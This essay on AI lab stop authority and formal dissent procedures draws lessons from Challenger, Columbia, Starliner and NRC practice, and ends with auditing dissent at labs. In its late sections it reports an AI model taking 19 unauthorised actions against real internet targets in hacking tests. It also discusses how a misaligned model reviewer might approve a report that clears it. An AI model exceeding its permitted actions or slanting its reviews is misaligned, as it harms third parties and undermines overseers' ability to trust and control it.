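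In *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), the NTSB examined 37 crashes and other serious accidents from 1978 to 1990. In 31 of them, a crew member failed to adequately monitor or challenge someone else's mistake. The captain was flying in more than 80 percent of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually split the flying about evenly. First officers may find it harder to correct a captain than the reverse, but captains may also take the controls more often in difficult conditions. Of the about 15 accidents for which the board had the information, 73 percent happened on the pilots' first day together. The study had no comparison group of safe flights, on which crews may also miss many mistakes.

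There is decent evidence that the training changes how crews behave. Paul O'Connor and colleagues pooled 16 evaluations in *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (2008) and found large improvements in attitudes and behaviour, but too little evidence to tell whether the training prevents accidents. Crew members also still stay silent despite the training. Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote surveyed 1,751 crew members at a European airline for *Silence That May Kill* (2012) and found that people had spoken up in only about half of the situations where they thought safety required it.

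Labs also need to convince staff that they won't suffer for using their authority to stop a model. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the three feared the company's messages about the dismissals had chilled open disagreement over safety. One said he was fired over how he communicated with METR, an organisation investigating the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI replied that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Outsiders can't settle who is right, but an engineer deciding whether to stop a colleague's training run will have her own view of the case. OpenAI could reassure her by publishing how many people have used stop authority, how often they were wrong, and whether any of them suffered for it.

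### False alarms, misuse and users who depend on the model

If 50 people can stop some or all of a released model and each does so needlessly once every two years, the lab will have 25 needless stops a year. The harm depends mostly on how much of the model each stop disables and for how long. If each stop removes the same function for an hour, users lose that function for about 0.3 percent of the year. If each takes the whole model down for a day, they lose everything for about 7 percent of the year. A lab can therefore let many people disable one function briefly, but it should let very few shut down the whole model.

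Responders who get frequent false alarms also learn to ignore real ones. OpenAI made the first safeguards for its long-running model deliberately cautious, then tuned them to interrupt less often. Starting cautiously works well for an internal model, whose users can put up with interruptions for a few weeks. For a released model, a lab can run a new monitor silently on real traffic and count its false alarms before letting it trigger a stop.

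Someone could also misuse the power to stop a model. An engineer might use it to protest against a company policy, or a team might pause a rival team's run to get its computing time. If a lab is quick to stop models, outsiders could send it fake jailbreaks during a competitor's launch. The lab should record who stopped what and why, and require a second person to agree before anyone repeats a stop on the same evidence. It should discipline people only for acting in bad faith, because people would soon avoid using the power if they were punished for honest mistakes.

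The most serious objection to letting a safety engineer stop a model is that the stop may harm users. A research team can wait until morning for the model to come back, but a hospital that uses it to sort urgent messages may not be able to. Staff who know about such users should therefore be able to challenge a stop as easily as a safety engineer can order one. The arrangement below is one way to do this, though nobody has tested it as a whole.

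| Action | Who may order it | What it takes to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause an internal test or training run | Anyone working on it or on call | An approver outside the project has seen the fix survive an attack |
| Switch off one function of a released model | Any on-call safety or security engineer | An approver agrees that the alarm was false, or that a fix works; anyone may ask for an answer within two hours |
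| Roll back a released model | The incident commander | Tests show that the newer version no longer has the fault |
| Withdraw a released model | The decider, or two on-call staff from different teams if the decider doesn't answer within 15 minutes | A fix passes the same tests, and the model returns to vetted users first |

If an engineer switches off biology answers at 2 a.m. and a hospital's night staff rely on them, the approver can restore them for that hospital alone, as with the public health team in the earlier examples. Everyone else waits for the test results. If the lab tells customers in advance which functions it might switch off without notice, a hospital can keep an older model or a second supplier ready.

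## Formal dissent in spaceflight and nuclear regulation

The approver may refuse the hospital's request, or restart a model over an engineer's objection. A formal dissent procedure sets out what the person overruled can do next. It gives people the right to put a disagreement on record, obliges whoever receives it to pass it to more senior staff, and requires a reasoned answer after review by someone who didn't make the decision.

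POGO's *Stifling Dissent* (2020), a watchdog group's study of dissent channels in American federal agencies, distinguishes reporting channels, which make sure leaders know that someone disagrees, from resolution channels, which also investigate the disagreement and reach a conclusion. Agencies mostly use resolution channels where the disagreements are technical. Arguments over a jailbreak are technical too, so an AI lab should want a channel that resolves them. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's reactors, both have resolution channels. NASA created its current version after the second of two disasters in which engineers had voiced concerns before the crew died.

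### The night before Challenger

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the next morning's launch of Challenger. The boosters came in segments, and the joints between them were sealed against hot gas by rubber O-rings, which become stiff and slow to fill a gap when cold. Thiokol expected the O-rings to be at about 29°F at launch. On the coldest earlier launch, at 53°F, gas had leaked past a seal and left more soot than on any other flight.

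In a teleconference with NASA, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F. NASA's managers objected that a flight at 75°F had leaked too, so temperature didn't seem to explain the damage. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster programme, also complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. His complaint was partly fair, and it is a good reason to write such rules earlier.

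The engineers could have made a stronger case. The people on the call compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* also included the flights without damage. O-rings were damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage would have been only about 1 in 300.

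Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, described the argument in testimony that the Rogers Commission published. He said the data weren't conclusive but pointed in the wrong direction, and the launch was far outside anyone's experience. NASA asked Thiokol to reassess, and Thiokol's people in Utah asked for about five minutes off the line to talk among themselves.

The Thiokol group was off the call for about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers voted to launch without polling the engineers. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody in Utah spoke. McDonald refused to sign the new recommendation, so another Thiokol manager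 signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

In *Ethical Decisions*, Boisjoly blames the private caucus, which he considers an unethical way to reach the decision. The caucus hid from NASA what it most needed to know, that the company's managers had overruled engineers who still disagreed. NASA's managers heard only that the company had changed its position.

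Lund told the commission that he had found himself trying to prove the boosters wouldn't work, when a contractor normally had to prove that they would. Nobody could have proved either with the evidence available that night, so whichever side had the burden of proof was going to lose. During the call, that burden had shifted to the people who wanted to delay the launch.

The objection also didn't reach the officials who made the final decision. The Rogers Commission found that they didn't know about the written advice against launching below 53°F, or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch. The Commission thought they would very probably have postponed if they had known all the facts, though that is a guess.

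### How a fault becomes normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a less comfortable explanation, which she called the normalisation of deviance. A group sees something the design doesn't allow, finds a reason to think it tolerable, and then judges the next case against the last one it accepted. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses Vaughan's book alongside other views of the disaster.

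The booster joints weren't supposed to leak. When hot gas first damaged an O-ring, in 1981, engineers studied the damage and concluded that there was enough margin to keep flying. Later damage was somewhat worse, and they accepted that too. The Rogers Commission gives much the same account. NASA and Thiokol first overlooked the faulty joint, then failed to fix it once they knew about it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. Vaughan differs mainly over motive. She found little evidence that managers knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. In her account, they mostly followed NASA's rules and believed the launch was safe, partly because Thiokol's own engineers had helped to justify earlier flights with damaged seals.

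If she is right, neither more honest managers nor a procedure that catches only misconduct would have saved Challenger. But people can't treat every strange result as an emergency, and some are harmless. It helps to ask whether anyone has found out why a result is harmless or has only noticed that nothing bad has happened so far. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. Even if each flight had carried a 10 percent chance of disaster, NASA would have had about an 8 percent chance of completing the first 24 safely.

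The OpenAI staff who let a hacking test continue in June 2026 may have made a similar mistake. A lab can partly guard against this by comparing each new anomaly with what the original design permits and counting the exceptions it has made.

### Three requests for pictures of Columbia

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the space shuttle Columbia's external fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. According to *Decision Making at NASA*, a chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, engineers had considered foam loss dangerous early in the shuttle programme. Shuttles had since returned safely after losing chunks as big as a briefcase, and by 2003 NASA was treating foam mostly as a maintenance problem.

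Engineers wanted the military to photograph Columbia's wing in orbit. The accident investigation board counted three requests for images and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to Spaceflight Now. NASA never got the pictures. The shuttle broke up on its way home on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven.

Wald and Schwartz (2003) reported in *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* that the leader of the mission management team knew nothing of the three requests for images. NASA formally withdrew one of them, and a top official at headquarters turned down an offer of help from an Air Force surveillance agency. By the board's account, the team leader did hear that somebody wanted images. She asked several people to find out who needed them, but found nobody who would call them a requirement and never reached the engineers assessing the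 damage.

Those engineers needed pictures to show that the wing was damaged, but managers wanted evidence of damage before they would ask for pictures. One of the engineers, Rodney Rocha, drafted but never sent an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". The board saw the same reversal of the burden of proof as in 1986, with engineers having to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

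The pictures might have mattered, because a study for the board found that the shuttle Atlantis could perhaps have rescued the crew, at considerable risk, if NASA had learned of the damage early in the flight. Asking for the pictures would have taken little effort by comparison. When a dissenter asks only for an easy test, the person deciding should need a strong reason to refuse.

The safety staff, whose job was to object, were also quiet. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that they could not provide "checks and balances" if they did not speak up. They depended on the shuttle programme, which they were supposed to check, for much of their funding.

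### Agree, accept or appeal

The board recommended an independent technical authority, with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA responded by assigning people outside a project's management to oversee its technical decisions. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* lists three such authorities, one each for engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. An engineer who thinks a launch is unsafe can therefore go to someone whose budget doesn't depend on launching.

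NASA also set up a dissent procedure. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, a team member facing a decision can agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and submit a dissenting opinion. A dissenting opinion is for matters important enough for the next level of management to review, and NASA warns staff that it is "a big deal". NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* slides add that everyone has a fundamental responsibility to express their views.

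Under NASA's project management rules, the two sides write a joint memo with the facts they agree on, their differing positions and their recommendations. The memo goes to the next level up, and the level above that is also informed. The dissenter gets the decision in writing and can appeal it up to the NASA administrator. In urgent cases, the two sides can present the case orally and do the paperwork later. NASA's *NPD 1000.0C* (2023) records that the agency renamed the procedure Formal Dissent in 2020.

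The joint memo is probably the best part. Thiokol's engineers and managers would have struggled to write one without somebody noticing that they disagreed about the data. The option to disagree and still support a decision is also useful, because it lets people record a doubt without starting a dispute. But people with serious doubts might choose it because it is more comfortable than appealing, so a chair should ask anyone who chooses it what would make them appeal.

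### Overruled on the record

A difficult case for the procedure arose in June 2006, before the shuttle Discovery launched on mission STS-121. The concern was again foam, this time from the ice-frost ramps, which are pieces of insulation over brackets on the external tank. According to Bergin (2006), in *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread*, a safety panel at NASA's Marshall center wanted to class the risk as "probable/catastrophic". The panel expected the ramps to shed foam about four times during the ascent.

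At the flight readiness review, NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, declined to approve the launch. They wanted to redesign the ramps first. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision* (Harwood, 2006) reports that Griffin disagreed with the "probable/catastrophic" rating. Spaceflight Now noted that this would be the first shuttle flight with a system formally in the "unacceptable risk" category.

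O'Connor and Scolese then accepted the decision. In a joint statement (NASA, 2006), they said they still thought the ramps needed a redesign before the flight, but did not consider them a threat to the crew's safe return. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*, they reasoned that if foam damaged Discovery, the astronauts could shelter on the International Space Station until NASA launched a rescue flight. Their votes were against risking the vehicle, which Griffin was willing to do.

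Discovery launched on July 4 and landed safely on July 17, but the landing doesn't show who was right. A safe landing was 99 percent likely if the chance of losing the vehicle was 1 percent, and 90 percent likely if the chance was 10 percent, so it was only 1.1 times as likely under the lower estimate.

Still, NASA handled dissent far better this time than in 1986. The person deciding heard the objection from the people who held it, knew exactly what they feared, and answered in public. As they argued, the disagreement narrowed from the risk to seven lives to the risk of losing a spacecraft. The example calls for a little caution, because O'Connor and Scolese were among the most senior people in the agency, and a junior engineer would have found it harder to vote no in front of the administrator.

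### Starliner's empty seats

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station on its first crewed test. Helium leaked and several thrusters failed on the way. NASA had to decide whether the astronauts should come home in Starliner or wait for a capsule from Boeing's rival, SpaceX. Boeing argued that its capsule was safe. On August 24, 80 days after launch, NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty because the agency was too unsure how the thrusters would behave.

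The capsule landed without serious trouble in September, so the astronauts would probably have survived the trip. Refusing was still reasonable because NASA had placed the burden of proof on the people who wanted to use the capsule, and they couldn't meet it. But it kept the astronauts in space much longer than the planned eight to 14 days, and they didn't get home until March 2025.

NASA's later investigation was much harsher about everything else. When the agency released the report in February 2026, its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the most troubling failure was one of "decision making and leadership" (Michigan Public, 2026). According to the report, the mission preserved the crew's safety, but investigators still hadn't found the root cause of the thruster failures. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* notes that Isaacman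 saw mistakes from the programme's start. Thrusters had already failed on an uncrewed test in 2022, so the decision to put people aboard looks a lot like normalised deviance.

NASA also took until 2026 to put the flight in its most serious class of mishap. Isaacman blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing on board and flights on track, according to ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026). A lab could easily give in to similar pressure over an important customer or a flagship model. NASA got the most visible decision right, but by its own later account the programme had been making bad decisions for years. If people use a dissent procedure only for the final vote, it comes too late to affect most of the important choices.

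### Two procedures at the nuclear regulator

The NRC's staff decide technical questions about reactors, such as whether a plant may keep running with a worn part. They can formally dissent through two procedures, which apply at different stages of a decision. The differing professional opinion dates from about 1976, and non-concurrence began in 2006.

| | Non-concurrence | Differing professional opinion |
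|---|---|---|
| What staff can dispute | A draft document that they wrote, contributed to or have to review | A position the agency has already adopted |
| Who answers | The manager who approves the response, after the employee's supervisor has commented | An office head, after an independent panel has reported |
| Effect on the decision | The document can't go out until the process is complete | The position normally stands, but managers can act at once on an immediate danger |
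| Next step for the dissenter | File a differing professional opinion | Appeal to the agency's top manager or to the commissioners |
| Time before 2026 | No fixed limit; 59 business days in practice | A goal of 135 business days, plus 77 for an appeal |
| Goal since March 2026 | 11 to 15 business days | 11 to 21 business days |

In its directive on non-concurrence, the NRC (2020) asks the employee to describe the problem, its possible effect and an alternative. The employee can request a written evaluation, and managers shouldn't blame them for any delay. An employee who only wants their name off a document can ask for that instead, but then nobody has to respond to their concerns.

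A differing professional opinion gets a fuller review. Under the NRC (2023) directive, the panel normally has three members, including one from a list the dissenter can supply. Its chair usually comes from another office and can't be the dissenter's boss. The panel and the dissenter first agree on a summary of the issue, so that the panel doesn't spend months on the wrong question. The panel must ignore the dissenter's qualifications and possible motives. Its report doesn't bind the office head, who has to explain the decision in writing. A dissenter who fears exposure can have a manager file as a surrogate, though the agency can't guarantee secrecy.

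Staff use the two procedures a combined total of about ten times a year or less, out of thousands of decisions, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The results vary. Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, began objecting in the early 1990s to how the agency judged cracked tubes in steam generators. In 2001, a group of the agency's independent advisers agreed with several of his points and rejected others. Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed an objection in 2013 about earthquake risk there. The NRC rejected it in 2014 and then turned down his appeal.

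These cases are too few to give a success rate, and outsiders can't see all of them. In a recent paper on its inspection programme, the NRC mentions a non-concurrence about how inspectors screen out minor findings, but it put the objection and its resolution in a non-public enclosure. POGO looked at dissent channels in six agencies and found few public successes. A channel with a low success rate could still be useful, since managers may settle the strongest objections informally before anyone files a form.

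### Afraid of the form

Ten cases a year could mean that NRC staff rarely disagree seriously, or that they are afraid to file. The NRC studied this, and its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) contains the results, with some figures blacked out. In a 1994 survey, 25 percent of respondents thought the climate favoured using the differing professional opinion process, 40 percent thought it didn't, and some called filing "suicidal to your career".

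The share of employees who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45 percent in 1998 to 77 percent in 2015. But in the 2015 survey, about a third believed that the two procedures hurt people's careers, and half didn't know whether they did. About 62 percent were willing to use the procedures, and roughly 15 percent were not. Of those who were unwilling, 82 percent cited fear of negative consequences, or about one in eight of all employees surveyed.

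It is harder to say whether the fear is justified. In 2010, the agency's inspector general found several cases in which someone's performance rating fell just after they filed a non-concurrence, but couldn't show that the filing was the cause. The NRC also surveyed people who had used the procedures. Utility Dive reported from an unredacted copy that every respondent to the 2016 survey on differing professional opinions felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement. However, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, which is otherwise very critical of the agency, notes that there may have been only one respondent.

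The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020) was later, larger and less encouraging. Of 2,802 employees, 2,132 took part, and scores had fallen significantly since 2015 in nine of the 12 categories common to both years. Scores for the dissent procedures were among those that fell least, but ordinary staff rated the procedures significantly lower than the agency as a whole did, while senior and middle managers rated them much higher. A lab's executives should therefore not judge its dissent channel by whether they would feel safe using it themselves.

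### From six months to about a month

A goal of 135 business days is about six months, and an appeal could add nearly four more. The NRC's top manager, Mike King, told Nuclear News that the agency had been "pretty slow". Congress had told it to keep delays in proportion to the safety significance of each objection, and the president ordered broader reform in 2025. That October, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that promotes advanced reactors, also recommended faster handling and ways to settle disputes without escalating them.

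The NRC introduced the shorter goals in March 2026. Staff who review an objection now work on nothing else until they finish, instead of fitting the review around their normal jobs. The agency also checks whether it has already dealt with the same issue, and uses a new screening tool to rank each objection by safety significance. It tried the new process on two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days. Two cases are too few to show whether the answers were as good as under the old process, and neither was a differing professional opinion.

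Freeing reviewers from other work seems clearly right. Ranking objections by significance is riskier, because the dispute is often about how significant the objection is. In 2003, a screener who shared the prevailing view of foam would have ranked Rocha's concern near the bottom. Someone other than the managers whose decision is being challenged should rank objections, and the dissenter should be able to contest the ranking.

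The timing also worries some people in Congress. The NRC is revising dozens of regulations at once. In September 2026, a letter on the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) website gave the agency 15 days to supply a long list of information about the revisions, including the non-concurrences staff had filed. A filed objection can thus be useful to outsiders even after managers reject it.

### What a lab can borrow

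The NRC's fastest goal is 11 business days, and a lab may have six hours. Time isn't the only difference.

A launch can usually be postponed. Delaying Challenger would have lost NASA some money and a place in its schedule, so the dissenters were asking for the safe option. When a released model may be dangerous, people are already using it, and neither leaving it up nor taking it down during a two-week review is clearly the cautious choice. A rule that an objection prevails until someone answers it would also be easy to exploit, since either side could file first.

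Starliner is the closest of these cases to a lab's rollback decision, because the spacecraft was already in orbit when the problem appeared. NASA had time for 80 days of argument only because the astronauts had somewhere safe to stay. A lab's equivalent is a temporary restriction that removes most of the danger without affecting most users, such as limiting biology questions to vetted users. If one is available, the lab has time to argue properly before deciding; otherwise, the decision-maker has to choose first and hear the dissent afterwards.

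The NRC also has no competitors that could take its customers while a panel deliberates, and its panel members have no financial stake in the reactor. At a lab, almost everyone who understands the model owns shares in the company or reports to someone who does, so even a reviewer outside the chain of command can share the company's incentives. A lab could reduce this problem by keeping a few outside experts on retainer, with confidentiality agreements signed in advance. The NRC also allows its panels to bring in outside specialists.

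Lab employees probably also have more to fear than the NRC's staff, who are civil servants with legal protection against reprisal. Official policy has invited NRC staff to dissent for decades, yet about one in eight were too afraid to use the procedures. A lab that copies the procedures without the protections should expect a larger share of its employees to be too afraid to use them.

NASA couldn't test-launch a shuttle at 29°F, but a lab can run a suspicious prompt hundreds of times in an afternoon. At a lab, an experiment would settle many disputes of the kind that took the NRC months of reading. The procedure should therefore encourage the two sides to agree on a test more than to write better arguments.

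Three features seem worth copying almost unchanged: the joint statement of facts, the reviewer who wasn't involved in the decision, and the choice between accepting a decision under protest and appealing it. The number of cases should be manageable. The NRC had about 2,800 employees in 2020, so ten cases a year is roughly one for every 280 employees, and only a fraction of a lab's disputes would concern an emergency.

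### A same-day version

The version below takes three hours. Nobody has tested it, and the times are guesses that a lab should adjust after a few rehearsals.

| Time after the decision | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Within 15 minutes | The objector | Writes down which decision they dispute, why, what harm they expect, and what test or change they want |
| Within 20 minutes | Whoever receives the objection | Sends it on, unedited, to the decider and an on-call reviewer |
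| Within 90 minutes | The reviewer | Gets both sides to agree a list of facts, has someone run the most useful test, and makes a recommendation |
| Within two hours | The decider | Accepts or rejects the objection in writing, with reasons |
| Within three hours | Someone senior to the decider | Settles any appeal |

The reviewer comes from a list the lab draws up in advance. The reviewer must not have helped make the decision and must not work for the person who made it. The last row is awkward when the chief executive is one of the people deciding, as at Anthropic. In that case, the appeal should go to a board member who has agreed to be on call. If nobody answers the appeal in time, the decision stands and the full board hears about the dispute the next morning.

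During the review, the lab uses the mildest restriction that contains the reported danger, whichever side has objected. The decider may impose a stricter one if even two hours of exposure could be catastrophic, but the objector still gets an answer on the same schedule. A slower review follows within two weeks, partly to check whether the lab keeps making the same exception.

Suppose that at 3 p.m. on a Friday the decider chooses to withdraw a coding model because a researcher has used it to find ten serious software flaws. A security analyst objects that attackers can already find such flaws with other models, and that many companies are using this one to repair a flaw that became public that morning. She asks someone to run the researcher's prompts on two rival models.

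The lab blocks searches for vulnerabilities and keeps the model available for other uses while a reviewer from the biology team looks into it. By 4:30, the rival models have found eight of the ten flaws. The analyst was mostly right, but the other two flaws are serious and only this model found them. The decider drops the plan to withdraw the model, lets vetted security teams search for flaws again, and keeps the block for everyone else until Monday. The analyst still thinks this is too strict, because unvetted small companies will be exposed all weekend. She records her disagreement, chooses not to appeal, and starts phoning the small companies to get them vetted.

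## Auditing whether dissent was heard

The analyst who decided not to appeal has left her disagreement on file. Six months later, a board member or a regulator may want to know whether the decider took it seriously. They can't judge this from the outcome, because a decider can ignore a good objection and get lucky. They need an audit, which here means a review of the decision by someone who took no part in it.

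### Five checks and how to fake them

An auditor can reasonably call an objection heard if someone voiced it, it was recorded in the objector's own terms, the decision-maker saw it before deciding and answered it with reasons, and someone later compared it with what happened. A lab that only wants to look open to criticism can fake all five of these, though most fakes leave evidence.

| Check | How someone could fake it | Evidence that would expose the fake |
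|---|---|---|
| Someone voiced the objection | A manager asks a friendly colleague to file a mild one | Chat messages from that day contain sharper objections that nobody filed |
| The record uses its author's terms | A summary turns "this gives people a working recipe" into "some concerns about biology" | The original message, or the author's reaction when the auditor shows them the entry |
| The decider saw it before deciding | Someone adds the objection to the file afterwards | Edit histories, and the time at which engineers received their instructions |
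| The decider answered with reasons | The decider pastes in "we considered all views carefully" | The same words under other objections |
| Somebody compared it with the outcome | The lab reviews only the objections that turned out wrong | A complete list of objections, each with a review date set at the time |

People can also distort an objection unintentionally. An incident manager who summarises five objections in a hurry will probably weaken all of them. In the GPT-4o case, an auditor could have compared the testers' official comments with the Slack channel about sycophancy to see whether the precise complaint ever reached whoever approved the launch. The simplest protection is to have the objector approve the entry.

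Timing is harder to fake because computers log it automatically. If engineers began withdrawing a model at 4:10 p.m. and the decider first opened the objection at 4:25, the decider's reply, however thoughtful, justified a decision they had already made. When a decider has to act before reading an objection, the record should say so, and the auditor should look for signs that the decider was still willing to reverse course, such as a test they ordered after reading it.

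A decision can pass every audit check and still be wrong. It can also fail the audit even though the decider listened to dissent, for example if someone objected in a corridor and the decider immediately changed the plan without recording the objection.

### Twelve decisions without an objection

Sometimes an auditor finds no objections to check. Suppose a lab made twelve urgent decisions last year and recorded no dissent about any of them, but a confidential survey of the people involved suggests a 20 percent chance, for each decision, that at least one person privately had a serious objection. If every such objection reached the record, each decision would have an 80 percent chance of showing no dissent, and the chance that all twelve would show none would be 0.8^12, or about 7 percent.

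The 7 percent is the chance of a blank year if the lab's records work, so it doesn't imply a 93 percent chance that the lab is suppressing dissent. The chance that the records work given a blank year also depends on what the auditor believed beforehand. If the auditor thought there was a 20 percent chance that the records never capture objections, a blank year raises it to about 78 percent. If they started at 5 percent, it rises to about 43 percent. An auditor who examined 15 labs whose records work would expect to find about one blank year by luck.

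The result is also sensitive to the survey.

| Chance of a serious objection to each decision | Chance of twelve blanks if the records work |
|---|---|
| 5% | 54% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 20% | 7% |
| 30% | 1% |

The survey could easily be wrong by a factor of two. People who felt ignored may be keener to answer it, and people who know a decision went badly may remember more doubt than they felt. The 7 percent figure also depends on the twelve decisions being independent, but the same few people probably took part in most of them. Suppose one year in three is contentious, with a 40 percent chance of an objection to each decision, and the chance is 10 percent in the other years. The average is still 20 percent, but the chance of a year with no objections rises to 19 percent.

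Twelve blank entries justify an investigation but not an accusation, because they could have several causes. Staff may have been afraid to speak up, the chair may have forgotten to fill in the form, or deciders may have dealt with objections so quickly in conversation that nobody wrote them down. The last would be a good sign. The auditor could pick four of the decisions at random and ask each participant privately what they had wanted to happen and whom they had told.

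### A log that could only be blank

Anthropic pays outside vendors to have people chat with its models and rate the answers. In April 2026, it discovered that its clean record for these chats was worthless. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers that block help with biological weapons had not run on any of this traffic since May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with those safeguards. About 50,000 people had access over the eleven months and produced around 133 million exchanges. The vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about.

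The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off the blocking. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's document, points out that the setting also turned off the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged. The log would therefore have been blank whether nobody had misused the models or thousands of people had. Because a blank log was equally probable in either case, it gave the audit calculation no evidence about misuse.

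Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, but the result depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed, which could be checked by reading a sample of the conversations it did not flag.

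Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February while the classifiers were still off, didn't treat the feedback platforms as a source of risk. In August the company changed February's rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". It also wrote that the discovery suggests an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Anthropic did the fifth check properly here, because it compared an earlier judgement with what it later learned and published the correction.

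It is unclear whether anyone noticed the gap sooner. Some red-teamers on those platforms were deliberately asking about biological weapons, and a few presumably realised nothing was blocking them. They may have assumed this was intended. An auditor would want to know whether any of them mentioned it, and to whom.

A lab can test for this kind of failure with little effort. It can use every route into the model to send a request that the classifier should block, and check each week that the block appears in the log. It can also have someone file a test objection, tell only the auditor that it is a test, and time how long the objection takes to reach the decision-maker unedited.

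### The argument over a risk rating

The August report also contains a trace of real dissent. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", mainly because of recent behaviour in hacking tests. In one set of 122 test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute, ten runs led to 19 unauthorised actions against real targets on the internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts of those runs when it published the report.

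Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" but that it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. Acting before the evidence was complete seems right here, because raising a rating is easy to reverse. But the decision "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides, according to a review that Anthropic published with the report.

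Outsiders can confirm that people voiced objections and that the company gave a reason for its choice. They can't read the objections in the original wording, or tell whether the two officers who approve Risk Reports saw them before giving approval. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could check both, since they receive the internal feedback. Comparing the rating with later events must wait for the next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027.

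It also isn't obvious that the losing side was the reckless one. Mowshowitz thought the published arguments for low risk were weaker than he had expected, and would be inclined to rate the risk "medium". Someone inside Anthropic who argued for "very low" was dissenting from a cautious decision, and deserves an answer as much as someone who wanted "medium".

### Claude reads the messages

An instance of Mythos 5, a Claude model, wrote the review that disclosed the argument. Anthropic gave it access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. The model first stated its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, then called the section candid and largely faithful.

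According to The Next Web, it also criticised one part of the report as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It said a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, so some evaluations had leaked into the training data. It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, when the company could have published an abstract version.

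Claude's criticisms of a report are much more useful than its praise. Suppose Claude would call 95 percent of faithful reports faithful, but also 70 percent of misleading ones, out of loyalty or because it missed something. Its approval then raises the chance that a report is faithful from 80 percent to only about 84 percent. But people can check a criticism without trusting Claude. If Claude writes that a data filter failed several times, an engineer can look up the failures.

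The section asked whether Anthropic's models, including Mythos 5, might be misaligned. If Mythos 5 were misaligned in a way the section ruled out, it would have a reason to approve the section. This conflict of interest goes beyond the mild favouritism that models show towards their makers. Another developer's downloadable model would be less exposed to this conflict.

Anthropic's answer to the review was rather thin. It called the criticisms fair and wrote that, with more time, the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail, but it published without doing so. Some of the time pressure came from Anthropic's own policy, which requires it to publish a Risk Report within 30 days of the last date the report covers. This report covers events up to July 15, so it was due by August 14. The review took 24 minutes, and Anthropic could have run it a week earlier.

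Still, few companies would publish a reviewer's finding that they had been too reassuring. The review would be worth more if Anthropic promised in advance to publish the next one, whatever its findings. Readers could then rule out that Anthropic publishes only the mild ones.

Such a model would be more useful for finding objections that were left out of the official feedback. It could search the messages around a decision, list everything that looks like disagreement, and compare the list with that feedback. People would then check the unmatched items with whoever wrote them. This wouldn't require anyone to trust the model's verdict, and it is fast enough for a same-day appeal. But staff who know a model reads their chats may start arguing by phone instead.

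### Anthropic's paper trail

Under Anthropic's written policy, an auditor would have a lot of evidence to examine. The board and the Trust receive the internal feedback on each Risk Report, and at least 200 employees receive the unredacted text, so many people could notice if the public version left out something important.

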